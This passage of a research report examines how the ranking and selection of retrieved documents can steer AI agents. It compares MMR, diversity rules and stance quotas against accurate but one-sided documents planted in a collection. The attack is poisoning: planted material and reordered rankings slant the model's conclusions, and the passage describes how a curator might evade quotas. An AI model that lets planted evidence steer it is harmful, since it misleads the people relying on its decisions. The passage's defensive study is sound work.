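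The paraphrases changed more answers than the distinct documents in all four models. The gap was smallest for Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer in 73.7% of cases after paraphrases and 67.3% after distinct documents, and largest for a Gemini 2.5 model, at 75.6% and 63.7%. However, paraphrases overtook distinct documents only as the sets grew. When a model changed its answer, it did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases.

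These gaps may overstate the effect. A model can always write another paraphrase, but the average question had fewer than five documents on each side, so the distinct evidence would often have run out before the set reached ten. The models are also fairly old, and Naphade found that larger models generally shifted less after reading.

Naphade also tried starting each set with one document from each side. Models then changed their answers less often, and in Llama 3.1 70B extra paraphrases stopped having an effect sooner than extra distinct documents did. In some of the smaller models, the paraphrases still had more influence than the distinct documents. Naphade suggests removing duplicates as a remedy but did not test it.

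Asking the model which document swayed it most is unreliable. On only 26% of questions, Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the document whose removal would shift its answer most.

Repetition can also harm an agent simply because copies take up places on the list, so the agent never receives the documents that would have filled them.

### The cost when nothing is repeated

Brouillette and colleagues ran several ranking methods on the same candidate pools to measure this crowding-out and how much relevance is lost in preventing it. Their main dataset was HotpotQA, whose 7,405 questions each require two Wikipedia articles. Each method chose five passages from each pool of about 100.

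Answering one question in HotpotQA requires the articles on King George V and on the 1925 Birthday Honours, a list of British awards. The table shows what three methods selected.

| Place | Relevance only | MMR, equal weights | RNG-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1925 Birthday Honours** | **1925 Birthday Honours** | **1925 Birthday Honours** |
| 2 | 1915 Birthday Honours | Edward VII | David Lloyd George |
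| 3 | 1924 Birthday Honours | George Champagne | 1915 Birthday Honours |
| 4 | 1926 Birthday Honours | Julius Meinl V | Henry V, Holy Roman Emperor |
| 5 | 1927 Birthday Honours | A. Thynn, Marquess of Bath | **George V** |

Sorting by relevance filled four places with honours lists from other years and missed George V. MMR removed those lists but replaced them with the wrong king and three irrelevant people, so it also missed George V. Only RNG-Score, the researchers' own method, found both articles. It penalises a document that is too close to a more relevant one, and an adjustable margin sets the threshold. With an extreme enough margin, it returns the same list as sorting by relevance.

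The next table shows results for all the HotpotQA questions, using pools without added copies. Coverage is the share of the needed articles in the pool that made it into the final five. For the last column, a recent open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered each question from those five passages. Maxmin serves as an extreme case because it ignores the query and selects documents that are as different from each other as possible.

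| Method | Vendi score | Coverage | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 3.08 | 78.7% | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = .9 | 3.16 | 78.0% | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = .7 | 3.38 | 72.8% | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = .5 | 3.73 | 58.6% | 41.6% |
| MMR, λ = .3 | 4.00 | 48.1% | 36.4% |
| Greedy DPP | 3.47 | 69.1% | 45.9% |
| Maxmin | 3.85 | 45.7% | 36.0% |
| RNG-Score | 3.14 | 79.0% | 50.9% |

More varied lists were generally worse. Equal weights lowered coverage by 20 points here, though they did almost no harm in the ten-document example. In that invented example, nearly all the documents are equally similar to each other, so MMR gives almost none of them an advantage for being different. In a real pool, some documents differ from the others because they have little to do with the question, and MMR favors them for it.

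Brouillette and colleagues suggest that the different passages needed to answer a question tend to be similar to the query and to one another, so selecting for more diversity replaces needed passages with loosely related ones. Earlier studies they cite found that such passages, which are related to the question but don't contain the answer, are the ones that harm a model's answers.

The loss persisted when a stronger model re-scored the pool first, as in many commercial systems. On HotpotQA, plain selection after this step retrieved 89.6% of the needed passages, compared with 84.6% for MMR and 80.0% for DPP. On another dataset, MuSiQue, plain selection beat MMR by more than 20 points.

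The most worrying result for widening an agent's reading comes from ArguAna, where the task is to find the counterargument to a given argument. Sorting by relevance had an nDCG of 38.3 out of 100, while DPP scored 1.0 and MMR 0.2. A good counterargument discusses the same thing as the argument it answers, so the two have similar embeddings, and methods that spread out their picks discard the counterargument. The researchers ran this test only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

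### How much repetition makes diversity worthwhile

The researchers then added near-duplicates to the pools while keeping the pool size fixed. They made each copy by shuffling the sentences of an existing passage. Half of the copies came from passages needed to answer the question and half from passages chosen at random. This was a deliberately harsh test, because copies of highly relevant passages are the most likely to crowd out the rest of the evidence.

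Repetition here means the share of all document pairs in the pool with a similarity above .95. MMR began to beat relevance sorting when that share was between .0012 and .0030. A pool of 100 documents contains 4,950 pairs, so the turning point was between about 6 and 15 near-identical pairs, which a developer could easily miss.

In the most repetitive pools, the five most relevant passages amounted to about 1.2 distinct documents. Coverage fell from 78.7% to 52.6% under relevance sorting but stayed between 72% and 75% under MMR with λ = 0.7.

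Repetition did this damage only when a question needed more than one piece of evidence. If the agent needs only one document, copies of it do no harm. Most of the scientific claims in the SciFact collection have a single relevant document, and on that collection neither MMR nor RNG-Score differed significantly from relevance sorting at any level of repetition.

Ordinary software also creates repetition, by cutting documents into overlapping chunks. The researchers imitated this with 60-word windows that each shared three-quarters of their text with the next. This hurt relevance sorting much less, lowering its coverage on HotpotQA from 78.1% to 75.0%. The best MMR setting reached 76.6%. Diversity helped more on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four pieces. DPP reached 86.1% there, compared with 73.2% for relevance sorting. These figures are somewhat inflated, because a window counted as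 a needed piece even if the answer fell outside it.

Any fixed method is risky when a developer doesn't know how repetitive a pool is. Brouillette and colleagues measured how far each method fell behind relevance sorting at worst, across all its settings and on both clean and heavily repetitive pools. Maxmin fell behind by up to 33.0 points of coverage, MMR by 30.6, DPP by 9.6 and RNG-Score by 3.9. Relevance sorting fell up to 22.0 points behind the best alternative on repetitive pools.

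MMR's loss depends heavily on λ. The 30.6-point loss occurred at λ = .3, while the loss at λ = .7 was 5.9 points on clean pools. For a developer who must choose one setting in advance, MMR with λ = .7 was the safest of those tested, never more than 6.3 points behind the best available choice.

### A rule for when to diversify

Because no fixed setting did well everywhere, Brouillette and colleagues propose deciding separately for each query:

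1. Sort the pool by relevance and take the top *k* documents.
2. Calculate the Vendi score of those *k* documents.
3. Estimate *h*, the number of distinct pieces of evidence that the query needs.
4. If the Vendi score is below *h* (or below *k*, if *k* is smaller), replace the list with one chosen by MMR with λ = .7. Otherwise, keep the list as it is.

A HotpotQA question needs two articles, so the rule diversifies only when the top five results amount to fewer than two distinct documents. A question that needs one piece of evidence never triggers the rule, because the Vendi score cannot fall below 1. The calculation reuses the system's existing embeddings and takes about 20 microseconds.

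The table compares the rule's coverage on HotpotQA with that of the two fixed policies.

| Copies added, as a share of the pool | Relevance only | Always MMR | The rule | Queries on which the rule diversifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 71.1% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 81.0% |
| 25% | 54.5% | 73.3% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| 100% | 52.6% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 92.9% |

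At every level, the rule came within a point of the better policy. Its threshold did not need fine tuning, since any value from 1.5 to 2.5 worked about as well. With other datasets and embedding models, the same rule usually lost less than a point on clean pools, but it lost up to two points on collections where a query has many relevant documents.

Answer accuracy followed the same pattern. With relevance sorting, the share of HotpotQA questions that Qwen3.8-27B answered exactly right fell from 50.8% on clean pools to 41.7% on the most repetitive ones. With the rule, the share was also 50.8% on clean pools but fell only to 47.8% on repetitive ones. On a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share fell from 63.4% to 49.5% with relevance sorting and to 55.4% with the rule.

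The researchers tested the rule only with *h* taken from the datasets' own labels, but a deployed system would have to estimate it. They also did not test the rule on paraphrased copies, the kind that swayed Naphade's models and that someone trying to steer an agent would probably write.

The rule also does nothing about an input that is one-sided without being repetitive. Suppose the question about office work needs two pieces of evidence, one for the policy and one against it. The top five documents all support the policy, but their Vendi score is 2.94, which is above 2, so the rule keeps all five. If d2 to d5 were rewordings of d1, the score would be 1.25 and the rule would apply.

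### Why other studies report gains

Two other studies report that diversity improves answers, even on some of the same datasets. *DF-RAG* (Khan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cuts long texts into chunks of 100 to 300 words and uses a variant of MMR to choose five. The full system also uses a model to break the question into steps, and it builds ten candidate lists with different amounts of diversity. Another model grades each list from 0 to 5 on how well it supports each step, and the list with the highest total goes to the model that writes the answer.

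With Llama 3.3 70B and 100-word chunks, the full system raised the F1 score on HotpotQA, which measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 51.1 to 58.1. The MMR variant alone, with one fixed setting for the whole dataset, reached 53.3. About two of the seven points therefore came from diversity alone, and the other five from having a model choose among the lists.

Even the two-point gain is probably an overestimate. For each dataset, Khan and colleagues picked the fixed diversity setting that gave the highest F1. The options included no diversity at all, so this version could hardly do worse than ordinary ranking.

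*Vendi-RAG* (Rezaei and Dieng, 2025) combines the Vendi score with relevance to retrieve documents, then drafts an answer. A second model grades the draft. If the grade is too low, the system rewrites the query, adjusts the weight on diversity and tries again.

With GPT-3.5, an old model by now, this approach beat Adaptive-RAG, an earlier multi-round system, on all three datasets tested. The size of the gain is unclear, because Rezaei and Dieng report 4.2 points on HotpotQA in their abstract, but the accuracies in their results, 58.4% and 47.0%, differ by 11.4 points. They also never varied only the selection method, so the gain could come from the grading, the rewritten queries or the diversity.

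Brouillette and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to repetition in the pools. They argue that chunks cut from one long text repeat each other, and that a system that searches in rounds keeps fetching overlapping material. They also point to two controlled comparisons on cleaner pools, in which MMR did no better than ordinary ranking. This explanation fits their own results well, but they did not run DF-RAG or Vendi-RAG on pools whose repetition they had measured. DF-RAG's extra model calls could explain much of its gain at least as well.

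### Varied documents, similar answers

All of these comparisons measure how content diversity affects whether the model answers correctly. They do not show that it prevents steering, because none compared an agent's decisions after mirrored selections. A HotpotQA question has one right answer, and the main danger is that the agent won't find the facts it needs. In the decision about office work, the agent might find plenty of accurate facts that all favour the same option.

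A more varied list also may not change what an agent concludes. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) studied open-ended questions that have several reasonable answers, including many questions on political and social issues. It generated ten responses to each question and measured how much the responses differed. Re-ranking the retrieved documents with MMR made little difference. On the political and social questions, the share of distinct claims in GPT-5.1's responses rose from 40.3% to 42.9%, about the same as with no retrieval (42.7%).

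The study's design may explain some of this. MMR returns the same list every time it runs on the same pool, so the ten responses probably drew on the same documents, and there was little reason for them to differ. But Hu and colleagues also found that each response tended to rely on a narrow part of the retrieved material and ignore plausible alternatives.

Their own system changes the instructions as well as the documents. After each response, a model lists the viewpoints covered so far and names one that is missing. The system then searches for evidence on the missing viewpoint and asks for a response written from that viewpoint. The share of distinct claims rose to 75.1%, with no loss of quality as judged by a model.

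The system searched for each missing viewpoint by name, whereas MMR can only select documents that are less similar to each other. Stance quotas also select by viewpoint, and researchers have compared them directly with MMR.

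## Stance quotas: reserving places for opposing documents

Ordinary retrieval reserves no places for either side of a debate and often leaves a view out. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected contentious questions from surveys and debate websites, along with the main perspectives on each. The retrieval systems they tested found every perspective for only 40% of the questions. The retrieved documents may also favour one side. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, cite an earlier benchmark in which retrievers favoured supporting documents (about 58.5%).

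### Two for, two against and one neutral

Yang and colleagues built a quota into software that sits between the retriever and the model. From the 50 documents that the retriever returns for each question, the software chooses five:

1. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question.
2. Working down from the top, the software takes the first two supporting documents, the first two opposing ones and the first neutral one.
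3. If the top 20 contain too few documents of any kind, it continues down the ranking as far as 50th place, looking only for the missing kind.
4. If places are still empty, it fills them with the highest-ranked documents left over, whatever their stance.

From the ten documents about office work, this rule selects d1 and d2, which support the policy, d6 and d8, which oppose it, and d7, which is neutral. Mean relevance falls from .93 to .894, or about 4%. The MMR list had a higher mean relevance (.918), but it contained four supporting documents and one opposing.

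The quota also takes away much of a curator's power to slant the list by reordering documents. Suppose a curator who opposes the policy ranks all the opposing documents first, then the neutral ones, then the supporting ones. Keeping the top five would give the agent no supporting documents, but the quota would still return d1, d2, d6, d8 and d7 because the top two documents on each side are the same. To change the list, the curator would have to reorder the documents within a side or remove some from the pool, which a later section covers.

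A quota does not compare the documents' content, so it keeps both near-duplicates, d1 and d2. Its list has a Vendi score of 2.94, the same as the original top five. Running MMR separately within each side would replace d2 with d3, which would raise the Vendi score to 3.41 and lower mean relevance only slightly, to .892. Yang and colleagues did not test this combination.

Some decisions also have more than two sides. People who oppose a full return to the office may want a hybrid arrangement or a remote-first policy, but both places reserved for opposing documents could go to arguments for remote-first work. An agent choosing among three suppliers would need places for each supplier.

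### Planting true but one-sided documents

To test the quota, Yang and colleagues wrote 210 disputed questions on 42 topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. They then planted accurate but one-sided documents, putting only supporting ones in one version of the collection and only opposing ones in another.

The poisoning share is the fraction of a topic's documents that someone added to steer the answer. For a topic with N original documents and n added ones, the share is n / (N + n). The researchers added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, which gave average shares of 6.4%, 11.9%, 14.4% and 18.9%.

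Claude Opus 4.8 read five documents per question and wrote an answer of three to five sentences. A second model, GPT-5-mini, labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels, excluding refusals and answers that a content filter blocked. Counting those as neutral would make a model that refused more often look more balanced. GPT-5-mini's labels matched labels reviewed by one of the researchers on 45 of the 50 answers checked.

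Before anyone planted documents, the score was +0.043. With no defence, it rose or fell steadily as the share increased:

| Poisoning share | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

If no answers were neutral, a score of +0.373 would mean that about 69% of them supported the claim and 31% opposed it.

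Some features of the test may have made the model easier to sway than a deployed agent. The prompt required it to use only the documents provided and not to refuse or call them insufficient, so it could not respond that they presented only one side. A language model wrote the planted documents, all 45 to 82 words long. Human-written campaign material would vary more and might persuade a model more or less.

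### Quotas, a prompt and both together

The full defence combines the quota with a prompt that warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh the best evidence on each side even-handedly. At the two highest shares, the researchers also tested the quota and the prompt separately.

| Documents added | Share | No defence | Prompt alone | Quota alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
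| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from the quota, which brought the score closer to zero by .186 to .287, compared with .019 to .130 for the prompt. The prompt hardly helped against opposing documents, which fits the weak effect of the warning in Usman's experiments.

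The gap between the two directions is the closest equivalent here to Usman's Δ, because it compares answers to the same questions after inputs with opposite slants. At the highest share, the gap was .698 with no defence. The prompt alone reduced it to .547, the quota alone to .115 and the two together to .005. By this measure, the quota removed about five-sixths of the steering and the prompt about a fifth. Each score has a margin of error of roughly .1, so the smallest gaps are only approximate.

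The full defence moved the score closer to zero by .106 to .350 across all four shares and both directions. The improvement was statistically significant in the six tests at shares of 11.9% and above. At 6.4%, it was not significant after correction for eight tests (p = .176), partly because there was less lean to remove.

Yang and colleagues changed the pool of documents itself, whereas both slanted lists in Usman's experiments came from the same pool of posts. The quota applies equally to planted documents and honest additions to the evidence, so it dampens the effect of both. If seven sound new studies had appeared on one side of a question, the quota would normally have limited them to two places as well.

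The researchers repeated the test at the highest share with models from four other companies:

| Model | Supporting added, no defence | Supporting added, full defence | Opposing added, no defence | Opposing added, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
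| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

The defence needed no adjustment for any of them. The improvement was clear except for Gemma with opposing documents, where the lean was already small. Gemma also had the most missing answers because of refusals and content filters, up to 18 of 210 in one condition, so its scores are the least reliable.

After the researchers planted supporting documents, all four models kept a small supporting lean even with the full defence, and the lean was distinguishable from zero in every model but DeepSeek. The planted documents may not be the whole cause. Triedman and Shmatikov found that models tend to take the "pro" side of a debate even when they are given no arguments. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured it on 57.7% of issues and Llama 3.1 8B on 78.8%, with three other models in between. If the newer models share this tendency, an even list would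 still produce a slightly positive score. Yang and colleagues suggest the same explanation, along with two others: the judging model's scale and differences in style between the two sets of planted documents. They have not yet separated the effects of the three.

### Fewer planted documents but a larger lean

Yang and colleagues also compared the quota with MMR and with a random choice of five documents from the top 20. This comparison gives the most direct evidence on whether an agent needs balanced stances or just varied content. All results in the table are for Claude Opus 4.8 without the extra prompt, at the highest poisoning share. The last two columns show the average number of planted documents among the five.

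| Method | Score, supporting added | Score, opposing added | Planted, supporting added | Planted, opposing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by relevance | +0.373 | −0.325 | 1.743 | 1.424 |
| Random five | +0.330 | −0.234 | 1.267 | 1.152 |
| MMR, equal weights | +0.197 | −0.148 | 1.048 | 0.900 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 | 1.181 | 0.986 |

MMR reduced steering. It left a gap of .345 between the two directions, about half the gap under relevance sorting, while random choice left a gap of .564. This is better evidence that content diversity helps than the fact-finding tests could provide.

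MMR also let in fewer planted documents than the quota did. Yet when the planted documents opposed the claim, MMR's answers leaned −0.148 and the quota's leaned +0.038, a difference of 0.187 that is too large to attribute to chance. When the planted documents supported the claim, the two methods differed by 0.043, which could easily be chance.

The number of planted documents is therefore a poor guide to how far the answers lean to one side. A list of four opposing documents, only one of them planted, is more one-sided than a list of two planted opposing documents and two genuine supporting ones. MMR allows the first list as long as the documents make different points. The quota allows two planted documents but also includes two supporting documents.

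However, the quota could draw on documents ranked as low as 50th when one side had too few, while MMR could choose only from the top 20. Some of the quota's advantage may therefore come from having more documents to choose from. Testing both methods on the same pool would settle this.

MMR also ran with only one setting, λ = .5. At that setting, it lost 20 points of coverage on HotpotQA by picking loosely related passages, and it might have done something similar here. Off-topic passages would reduce the planted documents' share of the results without adding any argument for the other side. The researchers didn't rate the quality of MMR's answers, so we can't tell from the comparison whether this happened.

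The attack also favoured the quota over MMR, because no two planted documents had a similarity above .95 and so MMR had no near-copies to remove. MMR would have more to remove if someone flooded a collection with rewordings of one document. The quota would still limit that side to two places if the classifier labelled the documents correctly.

### Telling supporting documents from opposing ones

A stance quota depends on accurate stance labels. To assign them, Yang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They started with a version its makers had already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, then trained it further on 1,898 labelled documents and a paraphrase of each. They always tested it on topics it had not seen in training.

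The classifier correctly labeled 90.5% of the planted documents. On the original documents, its F1 score was .973 for neutral documents, .856 for supporting ones and .848 for opposing ones. F1 counts both missed and false labels, and a score of 1 means there were none. In most of its errors, the classifier confused supporting documents with opposing ones. These errors damage a quota most, because a single one can turn a list with two documents on each side into one with three against one.

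The defence made the input worse for one question, about electronic voting machines. The top 20 documents included eight in favour and seven against, enough for an even list. But two planted documents supported voting machines by attacking a rival method, online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing because of words such as "condemns" and "disaster", which referred to online voting. The final list had four supporting documents, one neutral and none opposing. All four supporting documents were planted, compared with three in the undefended list.

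The classifier mislabeled at least one of the five chosen documents in 30.5% of questions when the planted documents were supporting, and in 23.3% when they were opposing. These errors occurred on short texts, with a median of 66 words, most of which took a clear side. Its accuracy could well be lower on company reports or long news articles, which may argue both ways and exceed the 256 tokens it can read.

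Another approach is to search explicitly for supporting and opposing arguments, but standard embedding models are poor at this. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested models by giving them a claim and an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. With the strongest model tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side.

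The researchers found out why by deleting words from the query one at a time. Removing the word that named the side, such as "supporting", hardly changed the query's similarity to documents on the wrong side. The model was matching documents almost entirely by topic.

Further training on pairs of opposing arguments cut the error to 2% on held-out examples of the same kind. But the trained model became worse at matching the topic. On arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results with the right side but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues reduced this problem by adding off-topic documents to the training examples, as well as arguments that a language model had edited to change sides while keeping most of the wording. On a separate test set, 84.5% of the results then matched both the topic and the side.

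Adding a standard re-ranking model after the trained retriever almost cancelled the benefit of training, raising the share of wrong-side documents from 2% to 35.3%. With the untrained retriever, the same model lowered that share only slightly, from 39.7% to 38.5%. Many commercial systems re-rank their results this way, so a developer who adds stance-aware search should check the final list as well as the output of the first search.

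Large language models can also balance rankings themselves. In *Modeling Ranking Properties with In-Context Learning*, Sinhababu, Parry and colleagues (2025) asked a model to rank documents by relevance and showed it one example ranking for a similar query, which mixed supporting and opposing arguments. The instructions never mentioned sides, but the model picked up the pattern from the example. The researchers report more balanced rankings with no loss of relevance. They judged only the rankings, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would answer after reading them.

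Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon use a language model to tag each document, before any search takes place, with the opinions it expresses on each subject and how strongly it expresses them. On seller forums and hotel reviews, the sentiment of the documents their system retrieved was 18 to 48% closer to that of the whole collection than with ordinary retrieval. In a blind comparison of 48 pairs of answers about the forums, people preferred the new system's answers 79.2% of the time.

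The new system balanced opinions but drew on a narrower range of sellers. On the forums, each list included sellers from 78.3% of the business-size categories with ordinary retrieval, but only 68.1% with the new system. A quota on stance could likewise fill both sides with documents from a narrow group of sources. Agrawal and colleagues measured how representative the lists were and which answers people liked, but did not test whether the system makes a model harder to steer.

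### What an average near zero can hide

After the researchers planted opposing documents, the quota's average score was +0.038, close to the zero that would mean perfect balance, because two opposite leanings largely cancelled out. In the 49 questions where the classifier mislabelled at least one of the five documents, the answers leaned towards the planted side by 0.143. In the 160 where it labelled every document correctly, they leaned away from that side by 0.094.

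The groups may differ in other ways, since questions that confuse the classifier could also be harder for the model. The two leans clearly differ from each other, but neither is clearly different from zero. With the prompt added, the difference between them fell from .237 to .132, a drop that could be due to chance.

A worse result could also produce an average score of zero. If a model firmly supported the claim in half of the questions and firmly opposed it in the other half, the scores would cancel out even though every answer was one-sided. An average over 209 other questions doesn't help a company that asks its agent one question about office work.

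A balanced list also leaves room for the model's own preferences. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, asked six models whether to buy or sell each of 427 large American stocks. For every stock, the model read equal amounts of invented evidence on each side, with each item predicting a price change of 5%. The researchers asked ten times, shuffling the evidence, and measured how consistently the model chose the same action:

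preference score = |number of "buy" decisions − number of "sell" decisions| / 10

The score is 1 if the model makes the same choice all ten times and 0 if it splits five to five. A model choosing at random would average about .25, because ten random choices rarely split evenly. Llama 4 Scout averaged between .75 and .96, depending on the industry, so for most stocks it chose consistently despite the balanced evidence. GPT-4.1 averaged between .34 and .48, not far above chance.

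The researchers then took stocks from the industries where each model's preferences were strongest and gave it more evidence against its preference than for it. When all the evidence was contrary, the models nearly always changed their decision. When some of it supported their preference, they did so much less often, even though most of the evidence was still contrary. Models with the strongest preferences changed their decisions least often.

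The experiment tested 2025 models, and Lee and colleagues note that a reasoning model might simply compare the stated percentages. But the results suggest a limit of any quota, because an even list that keeps the ranker from determining the answer may leave it to the model's existing bias. Steering as measured by Δ would then be zero, but the decision could still be badly biased.

Yang and colleagues also measured written answers rather than actions, and the two can differ, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro after slanted reading. Usman ran the closest test of how a balanced selection affects a decision, and the balanced feed left Llama 3.2-3B choosing remote-first work every time. But Usman built that feed from posts with known stances, so no classifier had to label them. An experiment combining the two studies would run an agent on mirrored rankings, with and without a quota that relies on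 an imperfect classifier, and record what the agent does.

### What a quota costs

To test whether the quota harms ordinary answers, Yang and colleagues ran the full defence on the original collection, which had no planted documents. Another model, GPT-5.4, blindly compared the answers with ones produced without the defence, using five-point scales.

| Quality of the answer | No defence | Full defence | Change |
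|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 4.719 | 4.876 | +0.157 |
| Coverage of arguments | 3.995 | 4.505 | +0.510 |
| Support from sources | 4.805 | 4.786 | −0.019 |
| Accuracy | 4.790 | 4.757 | −0.033 |

Coverage improved most, and the two small falls could be due to chance. The answers also became slightly more relevant, even though the rule often skips more relevant documents to fill the reserved places.

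Two people rated 50 of the pairs and also preferred the defended answers on every measure. Their ratings suggest that GPT-5.4's scores overstated the gain in coverage. On the 49 pairs that all three could rate for coverage, the improvement was .735 in GPT-5.4's ratings but .347 and .429 in the two people's. The model that wrote the defended answers also had the extra prompt, so some of the improvement may be due to the prompt rather than the choice of documents.

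This result is much better than the losses that MMR caused on HotpotQA, but the two tests measured different things. All 210 of Yang and colleagues' questions were disputed, and a good answer to a disputed question covers both sides. A question about the date of a treaty has no opposing sides, so a quota might replace the document containing the answer with a lower-ranked one that the classifier labeled as opposing. A system that handles both kinds of question would need to decide when to apply the quota, and Yang and colleagues did not test such a step.

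The quota adds little delay on a graphics processor. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds, or about 1.5% of the 5.9 seconds Claude typically needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took almost a second, or 16%. When one kind of document is scarce and the software has to label all 50, the delay rises to about 6% on a graphics processor and 65% on an ordinary one. The quota makes no extra calls to a large language model, so it doesn't raise the cost of using one.

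The software filled the reserved places in all but 10 of 420 cases, and in those 10 it found no neutral document among the top 50. It succeeded this often in large part because the documents came from a debate website with hundreds of arguments on each side. A company's own files are unlikely to be as balanced.

### How people respond to a slanted ranking

Psychologists tested similar remedies on people before AI agents existed. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), 3,600 people, mostly Americans, used a mock search engine to research the two leading candidates in the 2015 British election. Everyone could read the same 30 web pages, 15 favouring each candidate. One group saw the pages favouring David Cameron first, a second saw those favouring Ed Miliband first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate.

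The researchers asked people how they would vote before and after searching. With no warning, the number of people in the two slanted groups who chose the candidate their ranking favoured rose by 39.0%. A banner identifying the candidate that the ranking favoured cut the rise to 22.1%. Using the banner and also labelling each result with the candidate it favoured cut it to 13.8%. Only the alternating order prevented this effect completely.

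Noticing the slant did little to protect people. Without a warning, only 8.1% of people showed any sign of noticing it, and their votes moved further towards the favoured candidate than other people's (67.9%, compared with 36.8%). With the warning banner, the people who noticed moved less.

Warnings helped these readers more than they helped language models in most of the tests so far, perhaps because the readers could look further down the rankings. Those who saw the detailed warning spent more time on lower-ranked results, where the pages for the other candidate were, but a model given five documents in its prompt can't look beyond them. The warnings also differed. Epstein and colleagues told people which candidate the ranking favoured, while Yang and colleagues told the model only that the documents may be unbalanced. The classifier's labels would make a more specific warning possible,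 but the researchers gave the model only the text of each document.

The alternating order changed only the sequence of the pages, whereas a quota changes which documents the agent receives. A quota is therefore more powerful, and the choice of numbers matters more. Equal representation is easy to defend in a race between two candidates, but harder when the evidence is lopsided.

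## Calibration: matching a target mix, and who sets the target

A stance quota fixes the mix of documents in advance, regardless of the evidence, while calibration makes the mix adjustable. A developer first chooses a target distribution, such as 90% supporting and 10% opposing, and this choice is the hard part. The ranker then builds a list that comes close to the target without giving up too much relevance.

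### Seventy romance films and thirty action films

The standard method comes from *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a Netflix paper. Its example is a viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, and who could reasonably expect about seven romance and three action films in a list of ten. A recommender optimized only for accuracy may well offer ten romance films. If the viewer's taste in genres is the only information available, always guessing romance is right 70% of the time, while guessing romance 70% of the time and action 30% is right only 58% of the time (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3).

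Knowing which films are popular doesn't necessarily fix this. Using data from the film-rating site MovieLens, Steck estimated that people are about 2.1 times as likely to play the top film in a genre as the tenth. But this viewer prefers romance to action by 2.33 to 1, so the tenth romance film ranks above the top action film.

Steck's remedy compares two distributions. The target p(g) is the share of genre g in the viewer's history, and q(g) is its share in the recommended list. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the list is from the target:

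KL = Σ p(g) × ln [p(g) / q̃(g)], summed over the genres

q̃(g) = (1 − α) × q(g) + α × p(g), with α = .01

The second line is a smoothing step. If a list contained no action films, q would be zero for that genre and the divergence would be infinite. Mixing in 1% of the target keeps it finite.

A perfect match scores 0, and ten romance films score 1.13 against the 70/30 target. Eight romance films and two action films score .028, while six romance and four action score .021. Both lists are one film away from the target, but the less extreme one gets a better score. These scores use natural logarithms. *Introducing a Framework and a Decision Protocol to Calibrate Recommender Systems* (da Silva and Durão, 2022) uses base 2, which makes every score 44% larger, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

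The ranker then looks for the list that maximises:

(1 − λ) × (total relevance of the list) − λ × KL

In Steck's method, λ is the weight on calibration, whereas in MMR it is the weight on relevance. A developer who copies a setting of .9 from MMR to Steck's method will therefore put most of the weight on calibration instead of relevance.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from 100 candidates, so the ranker doesn't try them all. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever item gives the extended list the highest value under the formula. Steck shows that, for a closely related formula, this greedy method reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

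### Calibrating the ten documents

The same method works for stances. Suppose the target for the question about office work is 40% supporting, 40% opposing and 20% neutral.

| List | Supporting | Opposing | Neutral | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only (d1 to d5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 |
| MMR (d1, d3, d4, d5, d6) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Quota (d1, d2, d6, d8, d7) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

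With λ = .9, the greedy method first picks d1, the most relevant document. Adding another supporting document would leave the divergence at 2.40, but adding d6, which opposes the policy, cuts it to .74, so the method picks d6 second. Adding the neutral d7 third lowers it to .04. For fourth place, d2 and d8 would give equal divergence, so the method picks d2, which is more relevant. Adding d8 fifth lowers the divergence to zero.

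The quota selects these same five documents. A stance quota is therefore calibration to a fixed target, except that calibration, unlike a quota, can depart from the target to include a more relevant document. If λ were below about .44, the last place would go to d3, a third supporting document, because its extra .09 of relevance would outweigh a divergence of .11.

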